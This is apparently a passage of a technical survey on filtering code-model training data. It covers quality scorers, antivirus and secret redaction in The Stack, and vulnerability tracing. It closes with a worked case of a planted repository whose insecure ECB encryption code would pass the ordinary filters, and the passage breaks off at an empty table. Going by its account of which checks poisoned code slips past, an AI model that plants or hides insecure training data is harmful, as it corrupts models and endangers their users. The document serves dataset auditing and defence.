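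The full corpus of version 3 records the cluster number of each near-duplicate and the repositories that contain it. An investigator who suspects tampering can compare the copies in a popular file's cluster line by line, looking for one that differs only in a security setting. This search isn't possible in the training set, because the pipeline has removed the altered copies.

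## Learned scoring of code quality

File rules and duplicate removal leave billions of distinct, normally formatted files, many of which are of little use for training. Since 2023, several developers have trained classifiers to sort them by quality. Most have a large language model grade a sample of files, then train a much cheaper model to predict those grades and score the rest of the corpus. Grading every file with the large model would cost too much.

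A trained scorer evaluates a file's content, unlike a rule about line length, so it could in principle distinguish a script that encrypts safely from one that doesn't. Whether it does depends on what its developers trained it to detect.

### phi-1 and educational value

Microsoft's small code model phi-1 is the best-known early example of learned quality scoring. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined random samples of public code and judged much of it unsuitable for learning. Many files made no sense without other files from the same project. Others only defined constants or set up buttons and windows, and the interesting algorithms were often inside long, poorly documented functions. The team guessed that a model would learn better from code with the qualities of a good textbook.

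"Textbooks Are All You Need" draws on the Python files in the deduplicated version of The Stack and on material from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Together these sources held over 35 million files and 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 of the files, or 0.3%, by their value "for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts".

To extend these grades to the other files at low cost, the team computed an embedding of each file with CodeGen, an existing code model. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict GPT-4's grade from the embedding. They scored the whole collection with the forest and kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly a sixth. They give no cutoff score.

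Two published examples show how the forest scored code. The high-scoring file contains three short functions that normalise vectors and compute distances, each with a one-line description. The low-scoring file is the beginning of a plugin for the Vim text editor and initialises more than a dozen variables. A beginner would learn little from the plugin, though nothing is wrong with it.

To test the filter, Gunasekar and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on both versions of the data:

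| Training data | Training steps | HumanEval, one attempt | Problems solved (of 164) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 96,000 | 12.19% | 20 |
| Filtered | 36,000 | 17.68% | 29 |
| Filtered, plus synthetic textbooks | not stated | 20.12% | 33 |

The unfiltered model had stopped improving by the end of its run, and the filtered model did better with less than half the computation. The filtered model also made more passes over its data, about twelve over 6 billion tokens. BigCode's five-star filter had cut SantaCoder's data to less than a third and lowered the scores, while this filter cut the data to a sixth and raised them. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that the choice of files matters more than the amount removed.

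HumanEval also suits the filter, because its short problems resemble beginner exercises and GPT-4 graded the files by their value to beginners. The result therefore does not show that the filter would help with a large application. The filter explains only part of phi-1's score of 50.6% on HumanEval. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 29% after pretraining on the filtered code and synthetic textbooks, and fine-tuning on fewer than 180 million tokens of exercises written by GPT-3.5 accounted for the rest.

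### Selecting code with fastText

DeepSeek used fastText, a simpler classifier that combines vectors for a document's words or word pieces and applies a single linear layer to the result. It is fast enough to run over a very large collection on CPUs.

For *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected GitHub repositories created before November 2023, filtered them with line, letter and data-format rules like StarCoder's, then removed near-duplicates. This left 821 billion tokens of code and 185 billion tokens of related text, such as documentation and issues. Separately, they picked out high-quality source code by hand, including files with detailed descriptions, and used it as a seed for training fastText to find similar code. After two rounds of collection, they had 94 billion tokens.

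A high score here means that a file resembles the examples Zhu and colleagues chose, and they state no cutoff. The classifier also appears to discard nothing. The reported total of 1,170 billion tokens is the sum of 821 billion tokens of code, 185 billion of related text, 70 billion from web pages and 94 billion from the classifier, so the selected code was added to the code that had passed the rules. If some of the selected files had also passed the rules, the model saw them twice as often, but Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this.

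The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 experiments don't isolate the effect of the classifier, because the new corpus also covered 338 programming languages, up from 86 in the corpus of the first DeepSeek-Coder. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new corpus scored 36.0% on HumanEval, against 30.5% for one trained on the old corpus. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain, to 37.2%, but the model with that score was trained on twice as many tokens.

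Other developers have used fastText to find code-related web pages. Huang and colleagues trained it on 500,000 annotated pages for OpenCoder. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes how the developers of another code model trained it to separate Stack Overflow pages from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That classifier let through too much poor material, so they had a language model judge the pages, then trained a somewhat larger classifier and kept only the pages it scored 5 out of 5.

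*Seed-Coder* reports that ByteDance's fastText model found 99% of the code-related pages in a validation set, but only 45% of the pages it flagged were code-related. A fastText stage with these settings works as a coarse first pass, and a more compute-intensive model has to do the finer sorting.

### Arctic-SnowCoder's comparison of scorers

Gunasekar and colleagues tested one definition of quality. In *Arctic-SnowCoder*, Wei, Han and Samdani (2024) compared four by changing only the scorer's training data.

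The data company Snowflake trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in phases. The first phase ran for 500 billion tokens on a corpus of 400 billion tokens in 18 languages, without any learned quality filter. Snowflake then continued training from a checkpoint of this phase on only the 10 billion tokens that a scorer ranked highest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Each scorer it tried was a linear classifier that used embeddings from a small language model. Because that model accepts only 512 tokens at a time, Snowflake averaged the scores for the beginning, middle and end of each file.

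Like the scorer for phi-1, the educational scorer learned from a language model's grades, in this case 400,000 from Mixtral. The other scorers learned to tell examples chosen as good from random files. The good examples were synthetic code files, instruction data (programming requests paired with answers), or mixtures of these with files that the educational scorer had rated highly. The team tested the resulting models on HumanEval, MBPP and EvoEval, a set of 500 problems made by altering existing benchmarks. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

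| Data for continued training | HumanEval | MBPP | EvoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 33.9 | 7.4 |
| Random files | 15.9 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Educational scorer | 19.5 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| Scorer trained on educational files and instruction data | 21.3 | 37.3 | 10.4 |
| Scorer trained on synthetic code | 19.5 | 33.9 | 9.2 |
| Scorer trained on synthetic code and instruction data | 22.0 | 40.2 | 11.6 |

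Training on 10 billion more tokens from random files did not improve HumanEval or MBPP scores, so the gains in the other rows come from selection. The educational scorer raised the HumanEval score but left the model worse on MBPP than random files did. The best and worst scorers differ by only four problems on HumanEval but by more than 12 points on MBPP.

Wei and colleagues then tested how well each scorer ranked solutions to benchmark problems above random files from the corpus. The better a scorer did this, the better the model trained on its selection usually performed. They concluded that the key to high-quality data is its alignment with the tasks a model will later face. In effect, "quality" meant similarity to benchmark solutions. That is a reasonable aim if the goal is higher scores on those benchmarks, but it makes a file's quality depend on the test as well as the file itself.

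The team ranked files by score within each language and took the highest-ranked ones until they had a set amount of text. They compared two ways to fill the 50 billion tokens of the second training phase. Using the best 50 billion tokens once gave a HumanEval score of 17.4, while repeating the best 12.5 billion four times gave 26.2. MBPP fell slightly, from 41.5 to 40.2. The team chose four repetitions. Because the first phase had used the whole corpus, low-scoring files were excluded only from the second.

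### Stack-Edu and the use of graded data

Other developers continued to use educational grades despite the weak MBPP result for the educational scorer. The method comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), for which Llama 3 gave each web page up to five points for its usefulness in school teaching. For *SmolLM2* (2025), Hugging Face adapted the method to code to build Stack-Edu, a selection of "educational and well-documented code" from the StarCoder2 training data.

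*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) summarises how Hugging Face built Stack-Edu. Hugging Face started with about 450 billion tokens that had already passed StarCoder2's rules, covering the 15 most common programming languages. It had Llama 3 grade 500,000 code fragments from 0 to 5, then trained a separate classifier for each language and set the threshold at 3. This removed over 70% of the data, leaving about 125 billion tokens. Models trained on Stack-Edu scored higher on HumanEval than models trained on the unfiltered data.

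The classifiers often disagreed with Llama 3 on individual files. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.7 for most languages. If both were 0.7, Llama 3 would have graded 30% of the kept files below the threshold, and the classifiers would have dropped 30% of the files graded above it. The filter changes the overall mixture of the data, but whether it keeps a particular file near the threshold is partly chance.

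For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI scored Stack-Edu files with Hugging Face's classifiers, sorted them into buckets by score, and drew a weighted random sample from the top 20% of buckets in each language. In short training runs, this worked better than using Stack-Edu in its original proportions or taking only the highest-scoring files. The files with the very highest scores may all be similar, which would fit the loss of diversity that Huang and colleagues suspected in data filtered by stars.

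*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a classifier that sorted code files into three quality grades. The language model trained several times on files rated high quality and once on those rated moderate, and the developers dropped the rest. People helped train the classifier in repeated rounds, but to save effort they checked only the files it had confidently placed in the highest or lowest grade.

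### Seed-Coder's language model scorer

ByteDance built Seed-Coder to depend as little as possible on hand-written rules, whereas OpenCoder uses more than 130 of them with different weights. *Seed-Coder* points out that programmers disagree about many such rules. For example, extensive comments may help a model understand the code or may crowd the code out.

ByteDance sampled 222,066 files in 21 languages and had DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a large language model, grade each one. The published prompt has criteria under four headings:

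- Readability covers comments, formatting, names and structure.
- Modularity covers the division of a program into functions and classes with clear tasks.
- Clarity covers repetition, blocks of disabled code and leftover debugging output.
- Reusability covers syntax and logical errors, hard-coded data, and whether the functions are complete and would work in other projects.

A file receives a zero regardless of the other criteria if it consists mostly of configuration or data, contains hardly any logic, or has a comment showing that a tool generated it. All other files receive a grade from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-V2-Chat also wrote an explanation for each grade, but ByteDance used only the grades to train its 1.3-billion-parameter scorer.

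On 1,178 test files, the scorer's predictions were off by 0.91 points on average. When ByteDance gave every grade equal weight, the average error rose to 1.37 points, so the scorer did worse on less common grades. It had particular trouble with files that should have received a zero. ByteDance also compared DeepSeek-V2-Chat's grades with those of GPT-4 Turbo and an older DeepSeek model and found them consistent. This agreement is evidence that the grades are stable, though models with similar training may share preferences.

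The scorer removed the lowest 10% of files and left about a trillion tokens in 89 languages. Earlier steps had already reduced the raw data by 98%, so the scorer removed only about 0.2% of the raw volume. ByteDance supports its use with a chart of benchmark scores during pretraining, with and without the language-model filters.

ByteDance uses a Python function that turns a temperature into a word such as "Cold" or "Hot" to show that human reviewers can miss errors in well-presented code. The function has a neat description of every temperature range and an orderly series of conditions. But its first condition requires the temperature to be both below 0 and above 1, so it never prints "Freezing". At 35 degrees, it prints both "Normal" and "Hot". ByteDance does not report the score its own model gave the file.

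ByteDance also used the scores later in training, choosing whole repositories for long-context training by the average score of their files. It trained a fastText model to find another 130 billion tokens of particularly good code, using high-scoring files without comments as negative examples. It selected commit data mainly by popularity and activity, taking commits only from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance.

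When ByteDance used a language model to score web pages, online shops, pages about colours and documentation sites consistently scored high because their layout was regular. Forums scored lower, although they contained valuable discussions. ByteDance corrected this by setting different thresholds and sampling rates for each category of page, but describes no such correction for source files.

Developers can also combine learned scores with mechanical checks. ByteDance discarded files that failed to parse. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which describes Mify-Coder, combines score thresholds with parsing and test runs of selected code. A successful test run is evidence that a program works, but the program may still be insecure.

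### Rewriting files with a language model

Fujii and colleagues objected that filters discard repairable files. Their dataset, SwallowCode, contains 16.1 billion tokens of Python that a language model rewrote from files in The Stack v2.

"Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code" describes a pipeline that started with about 41 million Python files and removed those that would not compile, leaving 37 million. It then scored the files with pylint, which checks Python code for errors and style problems, and lowered the scores of files with excessive comments. Keeping only files that scored at least 7.0 out of 10 left 24.1 million. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then rewrote every remaining file twice. The first rewrite applied Google's Python style guide, with clearer names, descriptions, type hints and error handling. The second made each file work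 without missing dependencies, replaced slow algorithms with faster ones, and turned trivial snippets into more instructive programs.

The team measured each step by continuing the training of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, for 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code:

| Step | Gain on HumanEval and HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| Syntax and pylint filters together | about 1 to 2 points |
| Dropping files that a language model graded below 6 out of 10 | less than 1 point more |
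| Rewriting for style | 7 to 9 points |
| Rewriting for completeness and speed | another 5 to 6 points |

Fujii and colleagues left the grading step out of the final pipeline because rewriting used only 22% more computation than grading and helped far more. Style rewriting worked nearly as well on unfiltered files, and the filters added only 0.4 to 2.1 points. The finished dataset beat the Python part of Stack-Edu by 17.0 points on HumanEval.

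Style rewriting lowered the score on MBPP by about 10 points, and Fujii and colleagues then dropped MBPP from their evaluation. They explain that MBPP's tests require unusual function names, while the retrained model had learned to use conventional ones. This is plausible, but the headline results therefore leave out a benchmark on which the method did badly. The rewritten files also contain knowledge from a much larger model. When Llama 3.3 replaces an algorithm or expands a trivial snippet, the 8-billion-parameter model learns from Llama's programming as well as the original author's. Fujii and colleagues argue that the gains come from better data and not from copying the larger model's ability to follow instructions, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of improved human code from that of new code by Llama.

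Rewriting makes a dataset harder to audit than filtering does. A filter either removes a file or leaves its text unchanged, so anyone with a copy of a suspicious file can compute its hash and look for it in the filtered dataset. After a rewrite, the hash matches nothing, and a search for a distinctive function name may fail because Llama has changed it. The auditor must instead search the data from before the rewrite. This is possible for SwallowCode because Fujii and colleagues have published their intermediate datasets, but it would not be if a developer released only the final version.

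Rewriting may also change what a model learns from a tampered file. Suppose the invented script that encrypts a report in the weak ECB mode passes the filters. The style rewrite improves its names and comments but should keep ECB. In the second rewrite, Llama may change how the program works, so it might replace ECB with a safe mode, keep it, or introduce a weakness the original did not have. The experiments measure benchmark scores, which don't show which of these happens. Fujii and colleagues list "insecure coding patterns" among the remaining risks of the dataset.

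SwallowCode has influenced other datasets. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI built an 18.8-billion-token Python dataset from the same source, using similar syntax and pylint-style filters.

### Measuring influence directly

A grade is a prediction that a file will be good for training. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, tried to measure the effect itself. They let a model take a single training step on one file and recorded how its loss on a set of programming problems changed:

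`influence of a file = loss before the step − loss after the step`

If the loss falls from 0.8000 to 0.7997, the file has an influence of 0.0003. A positive influence means the file lowered the loss, and a negative influence means the file raised it.

Xing and colleagues trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of StarCoder data. They then measured how 20,000 files the model had not seen, 2,000 in each of ten languages, influenced it on problems from seven benchmark tasks, including HumanEval in three languages, a data science test and database queries. They first checked that loss was a fair substitute for performance. Across 20 saved versions of the model, lower loss on a task correlated with better results on it, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.96.

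The model generally did better after continued training on the 10,000 most influential files than on the other 10,000. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because influence was measured on problems from the same benchmarks later used for testing. For HumanEval, both steps used nearly the whole benchmark.

Influence measured after 20 billion tokens of training correlated at only 0.26 with influence measured after 100 billion, though the rankings became more stable late in training. A file that helps early in training may do little later. Influence also depended on the task, and files that helped on the data science test tended to hurt performance on HumanEval. A single quality score assigned to each file before training can't represent either effect.

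Xing and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade the educational value of the same files from 1 to 5, as GPT-4 had done for phi-1. About 90% received a 1 or a 2. Average influence fell slightly as the grade rose from 1 to 4, but the differences between grades were about 0.0001, much smaller than the variation among files in the same language. The grades did not separate helpful files from harmful ones, and neither did perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model.

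These findings seem to contradict the results for phi-1 and Stack-Edu. Part of the explanation may be that one training step on one file has a very small and noisy effect, while a filter changes billions of tokens. The files also came from ten languages, including Markdown and the little-used ANTLR, whereas Gunasekar and colleagues filtered Python and tested on Python. Even so, the gain of less than one point that Fujii and colleagues found for direct grading is consistent with these findings. The evidence for educational grades is strongest for small models tested on short Python exercises.

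Measuring influence for every file in a large corpus takes too much compute, because each file needs its own training step and test. The team therefore trained a small model to predict influence, using 20,000 measured files in each round, and used it to choose the next 20 billion tokens. Its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.16 at most, and the model trained on the chosen tokens did not do significantly better than one trained on randomly chosen files. Training the predictor on 80,000 measured files did not help.

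### What the scores measure

The developers use the word "quality" for quite different properties:

| Model or dataset | Starting material | What a high score means | Cutoff | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 35 billion tokens, mostly Python | useful to a beginner, in GPT-4's judgement | not stated | about five sixths |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GitHub code | similar to hand-picked code | not stated | apparently nothing |
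| Arctic-SnowCoder | 400 billion tokens, 18 languages | similar to synthetic code and instruction data | best 12.5 billion tokens | nothing in the first phase |
| Stack-Edu | about 450 billion tokens, 15 languages | educational, in Llama 3's judgement | 3 out of 5 | over 70% |
| Seed-Coder | deduplicated GitHub code, 89 languages | readable, modular, clear and reusable | lowest 10% | about 10% of files |
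| SwallowCode | 41 million Python files | few warnings from pylint | 7.0 out of 10 | 17 million files, and the original text of the rest |
| Influence study | 20,000 files, ten languages | lowers loss on benchmark problems | best half | the other half |

Most of the language-model grades are higher for code that is clear, documented and understandable on its own. These qualities, typical of a good tutorial, correlate only loosely with a program's importance. Operating system code that millions of people rely on may score poorly because it depends on hundreds of other files.

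None of the developers named in this section claims that a score detects malicious code. ByteDance's full grading prompt includes nothing about security or harmful intent. Its closest criterion is the absence of syntax and logical errors. Using ECB is not a syntax error, and it is not clearly a logical one, since the program still encrypts and decrypts its data. If DeepSeek-V2-Chat did deduct a point for it, the difference would be about the size of the lightweight scorer's average error. Xing and colleagues use "harmful" for files that raised the loss on their benchmark problems. Those problems test whether a program gives the right answer, so a file that teaches insecure encryption could count as beneficial.

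A file's score is therefore not evidence of whether it is safe, and the harmless Vim plugin received a low one. Filtering by score may still exclude some malware by accident, because attackers often disguise malicious scripts with meaningless names and long encoded strings, which would probably earn a low grade for readability. But the altered encryption script has the same names, comments and structure as the safe one, so most graders would probably give the two similar scores.

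A capable language model may well recognise a weak cipher mode if the grading prompt includes a security criterion. The small scorer trained on its grades would be the weak point, because in a method like ByteDance's it learns from one overall number per file, which doesn't show whether the large model objected to the encryption or the formatting.

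## Scans for malware, secrets and vulnerable code

Quality scores are poor evidence of safety, and few developers document a separate check for harmful content. BigCode documented an antivirus scan of The Stack v2 and built the detector used to hide passwords and keys in the later versions. Two researchers outside the project have since searched the dataset for files with known vulnerabilities.

### Malware scans of The Stack

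BigCode first removed malicious files in version 1.2 of *The Stack*. The changelog doesn't include the tool that flagged them or the number removed. In March 2023, Hugging Face employee clem (2023) posted *This dataset has 86 files that have been marked as unsafe* on the dataset's discussion page. Hugging Face distributes the dataset as large files that each contain many source files, so the 86 were probably these large files, each with at least one suspicious source file.

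For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues scanned source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues with ClamAV 1.2, an open-source antivirus program. They added unofficial signatures that SaneSecurity had published by 16 November 2023, except those it considered likely to cause false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000. It did not cover documentation, Wikipedia, Stack Overflow answers, scientific papers or the small mathematics and coding datasets.

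Most detections were in plain text (13,281 files), HTML (11,336), JavaScript (10,210) and VBScript (7,947), an old scripting language for Windows. Python, Java and C++ were not among the ten languages with the most detections, so each had at most 547, the count for JSON in tenth place. For Python, that is less than one file in 100,000. One signature, whose name suggests malicious VBScript, matched 11,876 files, and two of the ten most frequent signatures have names that indicate spam.

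These counts are for the code before filtering. Filtering would probably have removed many of the flagged text files anyway, because the StarCoder2 rules keep plain text files only if they have names such as "readme".

The documentation for version 3 lists no malware scan and warns of possible malicious code. The steps Hugging Face carried over from version 2 include licence detection and redaction but not malware removal. Most likely nobody ran a scan, although the omission doesn't prove it. An outsider could test this by running ClamAV over the VBScript files in the training set. If many of them match signatures that were already available in 2023, Hugging Face either skipped the scan or used a weaker one.

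### What a signature recognises

A signature is a pattern taken from a known malicious file, such as a sequence of bytes. The scanner searches each new file for the pattern and reports a match, so it can detect only malware that someone has already found, or close variants of it.

Antivirus scans can miss new malware. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of files for testing malware detectors, draws on VirusTotal, a service that runs each upload through about 70 antivirus products. According to the paper, these products use signatures for known threats, and heuristics and machine learning for new or altered ones. The collection includes 6,315 malicious files, gathered between September 2023 and December 2024, that none of the products detected at first. This number is not an error rate, because the builders selected the files for having been missed. BigCode used only one antivirus program with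 extra signatures, so it had less chance of detecting new malware.

Updating antivirus signatures more often would not catch the script from the section on file rules that encrypts its report in ECB mode. The script does no damage to the computer it runs on, so an antivirus analyst has no reason to write a signature for it, however long it has been public. The harm comes later, if a model trained on enough files like it recommends ECB to a programmer. A signature that matched `MODE_ECB` would also flag the library that defines the mode, the library's tests and any tutorial that warns against using it.

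### Redaction of secrets and personal data

Programmers often publish passwords, access keys and email addresses by accident. A model trained on their code can memorise these and output them to its users, so BigCode built StarPII, a model that finds and replaces them.

BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 short files, then trained a language model of about 125 million parameters on their labels to detect such data. The workers had found only a few hundred keys, so the team had two earlier models label another 18,000 files and trained the detector on those first. To limit mistakes, the team kept a key or password labeled by these models only if a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" appeared in the 100 characters before it. The extra files raised the share of keys the detector found from 53% to 81%.

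In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector found.

| Type of data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| IP addresses | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Names | 86.5% | 97.4% |
| Passwords | 70.9% | 96.0% |
| Keys | 62.4% | 80.8% |

StarPII misses about one key in five, and more than a third of the strings it flags as keys are something else. The older method of searching for fixed patterns was much worse, with a recall of 49% and a precision below 4%. The figures for keys are less certain than the others because the test files contained only 118 keys, so the recall has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and because the human labels were unreliable. When BigCode checked 300 of the annotated files, 22% of the strings marked as keys were not keys.

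A few rules then discard likely false detections, such as keys of fewer than nine characters. StarPII replaces the remaining names, email addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders, and IP addresses with made-up private ones. Lozhkov and colleagues used the same detector for The Stack v2, as did Hugging Face for version 3.

Redaction changes the text of a file but doesn't determine whether the file stays in the dataset. If a script contains the line `password = "blue-harbor-42"`, redaction replaces the password with a placeholder, so a model can't learn it. But the script still hardcodes a password, which is a security mistake, and a model can learn that habit just as well from the redacted version.

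The detector took 800 GPU-hours to process 815 GB of data for the first StarCoder model. At the same speed, the 15.9 TB of The Stack v3 training set would take about 15,600 GPU-hours. This is a rough estimate of the compute needed to run any small model over a whole code corpus, including one that looks for insecure code.

Only the training set of version 3 has been redacted. Hugging Face warns that the full corpus holds the files as the crawler found them, possibly with working credentials and API keys, and leaves redaction to whoever uses the corpus. Hugging Face identifies each file by a hash of its content, computed before redaction. An auditor who hashes the text of a redacted file will probably get a different value, and should search by the stored identifier instead.

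### Tracing files to their later versions

A scanner can report only the faults it recognises. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) avoided this limit by looking at how programmers later changed a file. If someone committed a corrected version, the earlier one was probably faulty, even if no tool can identify the fault.

The Stack v2 lists the Git hash of every file. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked these hashes up in World of Code, a research archive that covers the version histories of nearly all public projects and held more than 26 billion file versions. They proceeded as follows:

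1. They found the commits that had created each file version in the dataset, and any commits that had replaced it with a newer one.
2. They counted a replacement in any repository, so a fix in the original project also exposed an outdated copy elsewhere.
3. They treated a replacement as a bug fix if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "problem".
4. They treated it as a security fix if the message cited a CVE number, the identifier of an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

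The method doesn't require the text of the files, so it needs few resources. The study applied it to two lists published for The Stack v2, one of 583 million files and a smaller one meant to cover 17 popular languages. Most of the study's figures come from random samples of one in 128.

| Finding | Larger list (583 million files) | Smaller list (87 million files) |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
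| Share of the outdated files that a bug fix replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of the bug-fixed files whose fix cited a CVE number | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Files that were the first version | 61.8% | 55.3% |
| Share of first versions that nobody changed later | 94.5% | 95.4% |

Jahanshahi and Mockus counted every file in the smaller list that was later updated by a commit whose message cited a known vulnerability. They found 19,944, or about one file in 4,400, which is more than twice the rate at which the StarCoder2 scan removed suspected malware. The messages cited 6,947 different vulnerabilities. The median date of these security fixes was June 2020, so many of the fixed versions had been public for three years when BigCode assembled the dataset.

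The percentages for fixes are less reliable than the complete count. Jahanshahi and Mockus drew these samples from commits and wrote that multiplying the counts by 128 gives totals. This works for commits, since the sample for the smaller list had 83 security commits, which gives an estimate of about 10,600, and the complete count was 11,907. But the sample had 756 files with security fixes, which gives an estimate of about 97,000, nearly five times the number they actually found. This is probably because many commits in different repositories can replace the same widely copied file, which gives it many chances to enter the sample.

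The smaller list should be a subset of the larger one, but Jahanshahi and Mockus report that only 26% of it overlapped. It also contains only 87 million files, although it should cover Java, Python and 15 other languages. Lozhkov and colleagues counted 62 million Java files and 56 million Python files in the StarCoder2 training data, which already exceeds that total. The smaller list may have been incomplete, so the true number of vulnerable files could be higher.

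Commit messages are imperfect evidence too. The researchers read 20 randomly chosen "fix" commits, and three were not clearly bug fixes. A commit that upgrades a copied library may cite one CVE number and replace dozens of files that never contained the vulnerability. Some programmers fix security problems without citing a CVE number, so the search misses those fixes.

*Cracks in The Stack* assumes that vulnerable training files lead a model to write vulnerable code, but acknowledges that this was not tested. The poisoning experiments of Schuster and colleagues show that a model can learn an insecure choice from its training files, but those files all promoted the same choice. The smaller list has 19,944 files spread over 6,947 vulnerabilities, about three files for each, so few mistakes are likely to be repeated often enough to stand out from the surrounding code. The number of files that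 share a fault is therefore a better indicator of the risk than the total number of vulnerable files.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also infer that the 58% of files that programmers created and never changed are probably little used and of low quality. The SantaCoder experiment gives some reason to doubt that little-noticed code is low quality, because dropping all files from repositories with fewer than five stars lowered the benchmark scores.

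The method can help against one kind of tampering. If an intruder changes a file in an established project and the maintainers later repair it, the repair marks the tampered version as outdated, even if nobody wrote a rule for that kind of change. The method doesn't help before the repair, and it usually can't help with files in new repositories because they have no later history. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing outdated files with newer versions automatically. That would fix many old bugs, but without further checks it would also replace a sound file with a later, tampered version.

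### Misidentified origins

World of Code also records which project first committed a file, so Jahanshahi and Mockus could check the origin and licence recorded in The Stack v2. In the larger list, 90.3 million files (15.5%) appear in more than one project. For 67.4% of these, the repository named in The Stack was not the one with the earliest commit. Some of these mismatches occur because the pipeline prefers the copy with the most stars, which is often not the original.

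A wrong origin matters most if it comes with a different licence. Among the 60.9 million files with a different origin, 38.4 million had the same type of licence in both records. The remaining 22.5 million fall into four groups:

| Licence in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest project | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10.3 million |
| None found | Permissive | 9.3 million |
| None found | Restrictive | 1.9 million |
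| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 million |

About 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the larger list, therefore seem to come from projects whose terms BigCode meant to exclude. They are like a copy of the invented invoice project's parser without its GPL notice. The figure is an estimate, because the researchers applied each project's licence to all its files, and commit dates can be wrong.

Anyone can run such a study without BigCode's permission because the identifiers are public. To repeat it for version 3, a researcher would have to recompute Git's hashes from the full corpus, because Hugging Face identifies a file by the plain SHA-1 hash of its text, while Git adds a short header with the file's size before hashing. Files that Hugging Face converted from another character encoding would still not match. World of Code is recent enough for the comparison, because two of the three snapshots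 used in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) are later than the crawl for version 3. The snapshots are from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and together they cover more than 180 million repositories.

### Scanners for whole corpora

Newer scanners do more than match signatures, but the tests described here used software that people install, not training data. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a detector meant for millions of repositories. Semgrep, a fast tool that searches source code for patterns, first finds calls to sensitive functions. Joern then converts the code into a graph of its structure, and an algorithm extracts the relevant parts of that graph. The "code poisoning" in the paper's title refers to malicious code in software packages, not to poisoning a model.

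The main test set contains 6,444 packages from PyPI, the Python package index, and 9,545 from npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Malicious packages make up 49% of the first group and 36% of the second. In a training corpus they are far rarer, and this changes what an alarm is worth:

`share of alarms that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))`

Here *p* is the share of files that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful files that the scanner detects, and *f* the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake. Suppose that one file in 10,000 is harmful, and that a scanner detects 60% of harmful files but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100 million files, it would find 6,000 of the 10,000 harmful files and raise about a million false alarms, so only about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

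A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of the data is accurate enough for filtering training data, though not for accusing a package's author. The quality filters for Seed-Coder and Stack-Edu already discard far more than 1% of the data, so losing another 1% by mistake matters little. It would matter more if the mistakes were concentrated in one kind of code, such as cryptographic libraries or security tests, because the model would then see too little of it.

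Missed files are the more serious problem. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that add abilities to an AI agent. Measured against reference judgements, the scanners detected 22% to 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, and 51% to 75% of their alarms were correct. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged also deserved a flag. All three scanners flagged only 446 of the 24,148 skills that at least one of them flagged.

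*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports a similar disagreement on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of them, while SkillSpector, a scanner made for skills, flagged 49%. Dropping every skill flagged by at least one of three scanners would remove 52.8% of the collection. Skills consist largely of written instructions, so these scanners may do better or worse on ordinary source files.

None of these figures measures how well a scanner finds insecure but harmless-looking code in a training set. For the encryption script, static analysis, which examines code without running it, is the most direct approach, because a rule that reports calls using `MODE_ECB` is easy to write. The rule can't distinguish a planted file from a careless one, but a training filter doesn't have to, since a model can learn the same insecure practice from both. Static analysis is also manageable at scale, as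 Fujii and colleagues ran Pylint, a static checker, over 37 million Python files. A security checker would need a separate rule for each insecure choice and would miss any that nobody had thought to describe.

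## Which filters a planted repository would have to pass

No published scanner reliably recognises code that is insecure but otherwise normal, so keeping a planted repository out of a training set depends mostly on the ordinary filters. The published rules for these filters are specific enough to apply to an example.

### One new repository in seven pipelines

Suppose a new account publishes `ledger-tools`, a small bookkeeping project. It has an MIT licence file and twenty Python files of about 120 lines each, all written from scratch. Nobody has starred or forked it. Some of the files encrypt reports in the weak ECB mode, but they look like ordinary code. Assume the project went online shortly before each dataset's collection date.

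In the table, "hard" marks a hard filter, and "not documented" means the developers have not published whether they apply the filter. The star-gated example is the GitHub crawl of *daVinci-LLM*, which requires ten stars.

| Filter | Codex | The Stack v1 | StarCoder2 | The Stack v3 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | phi-1 | daVinci-LLM, own crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
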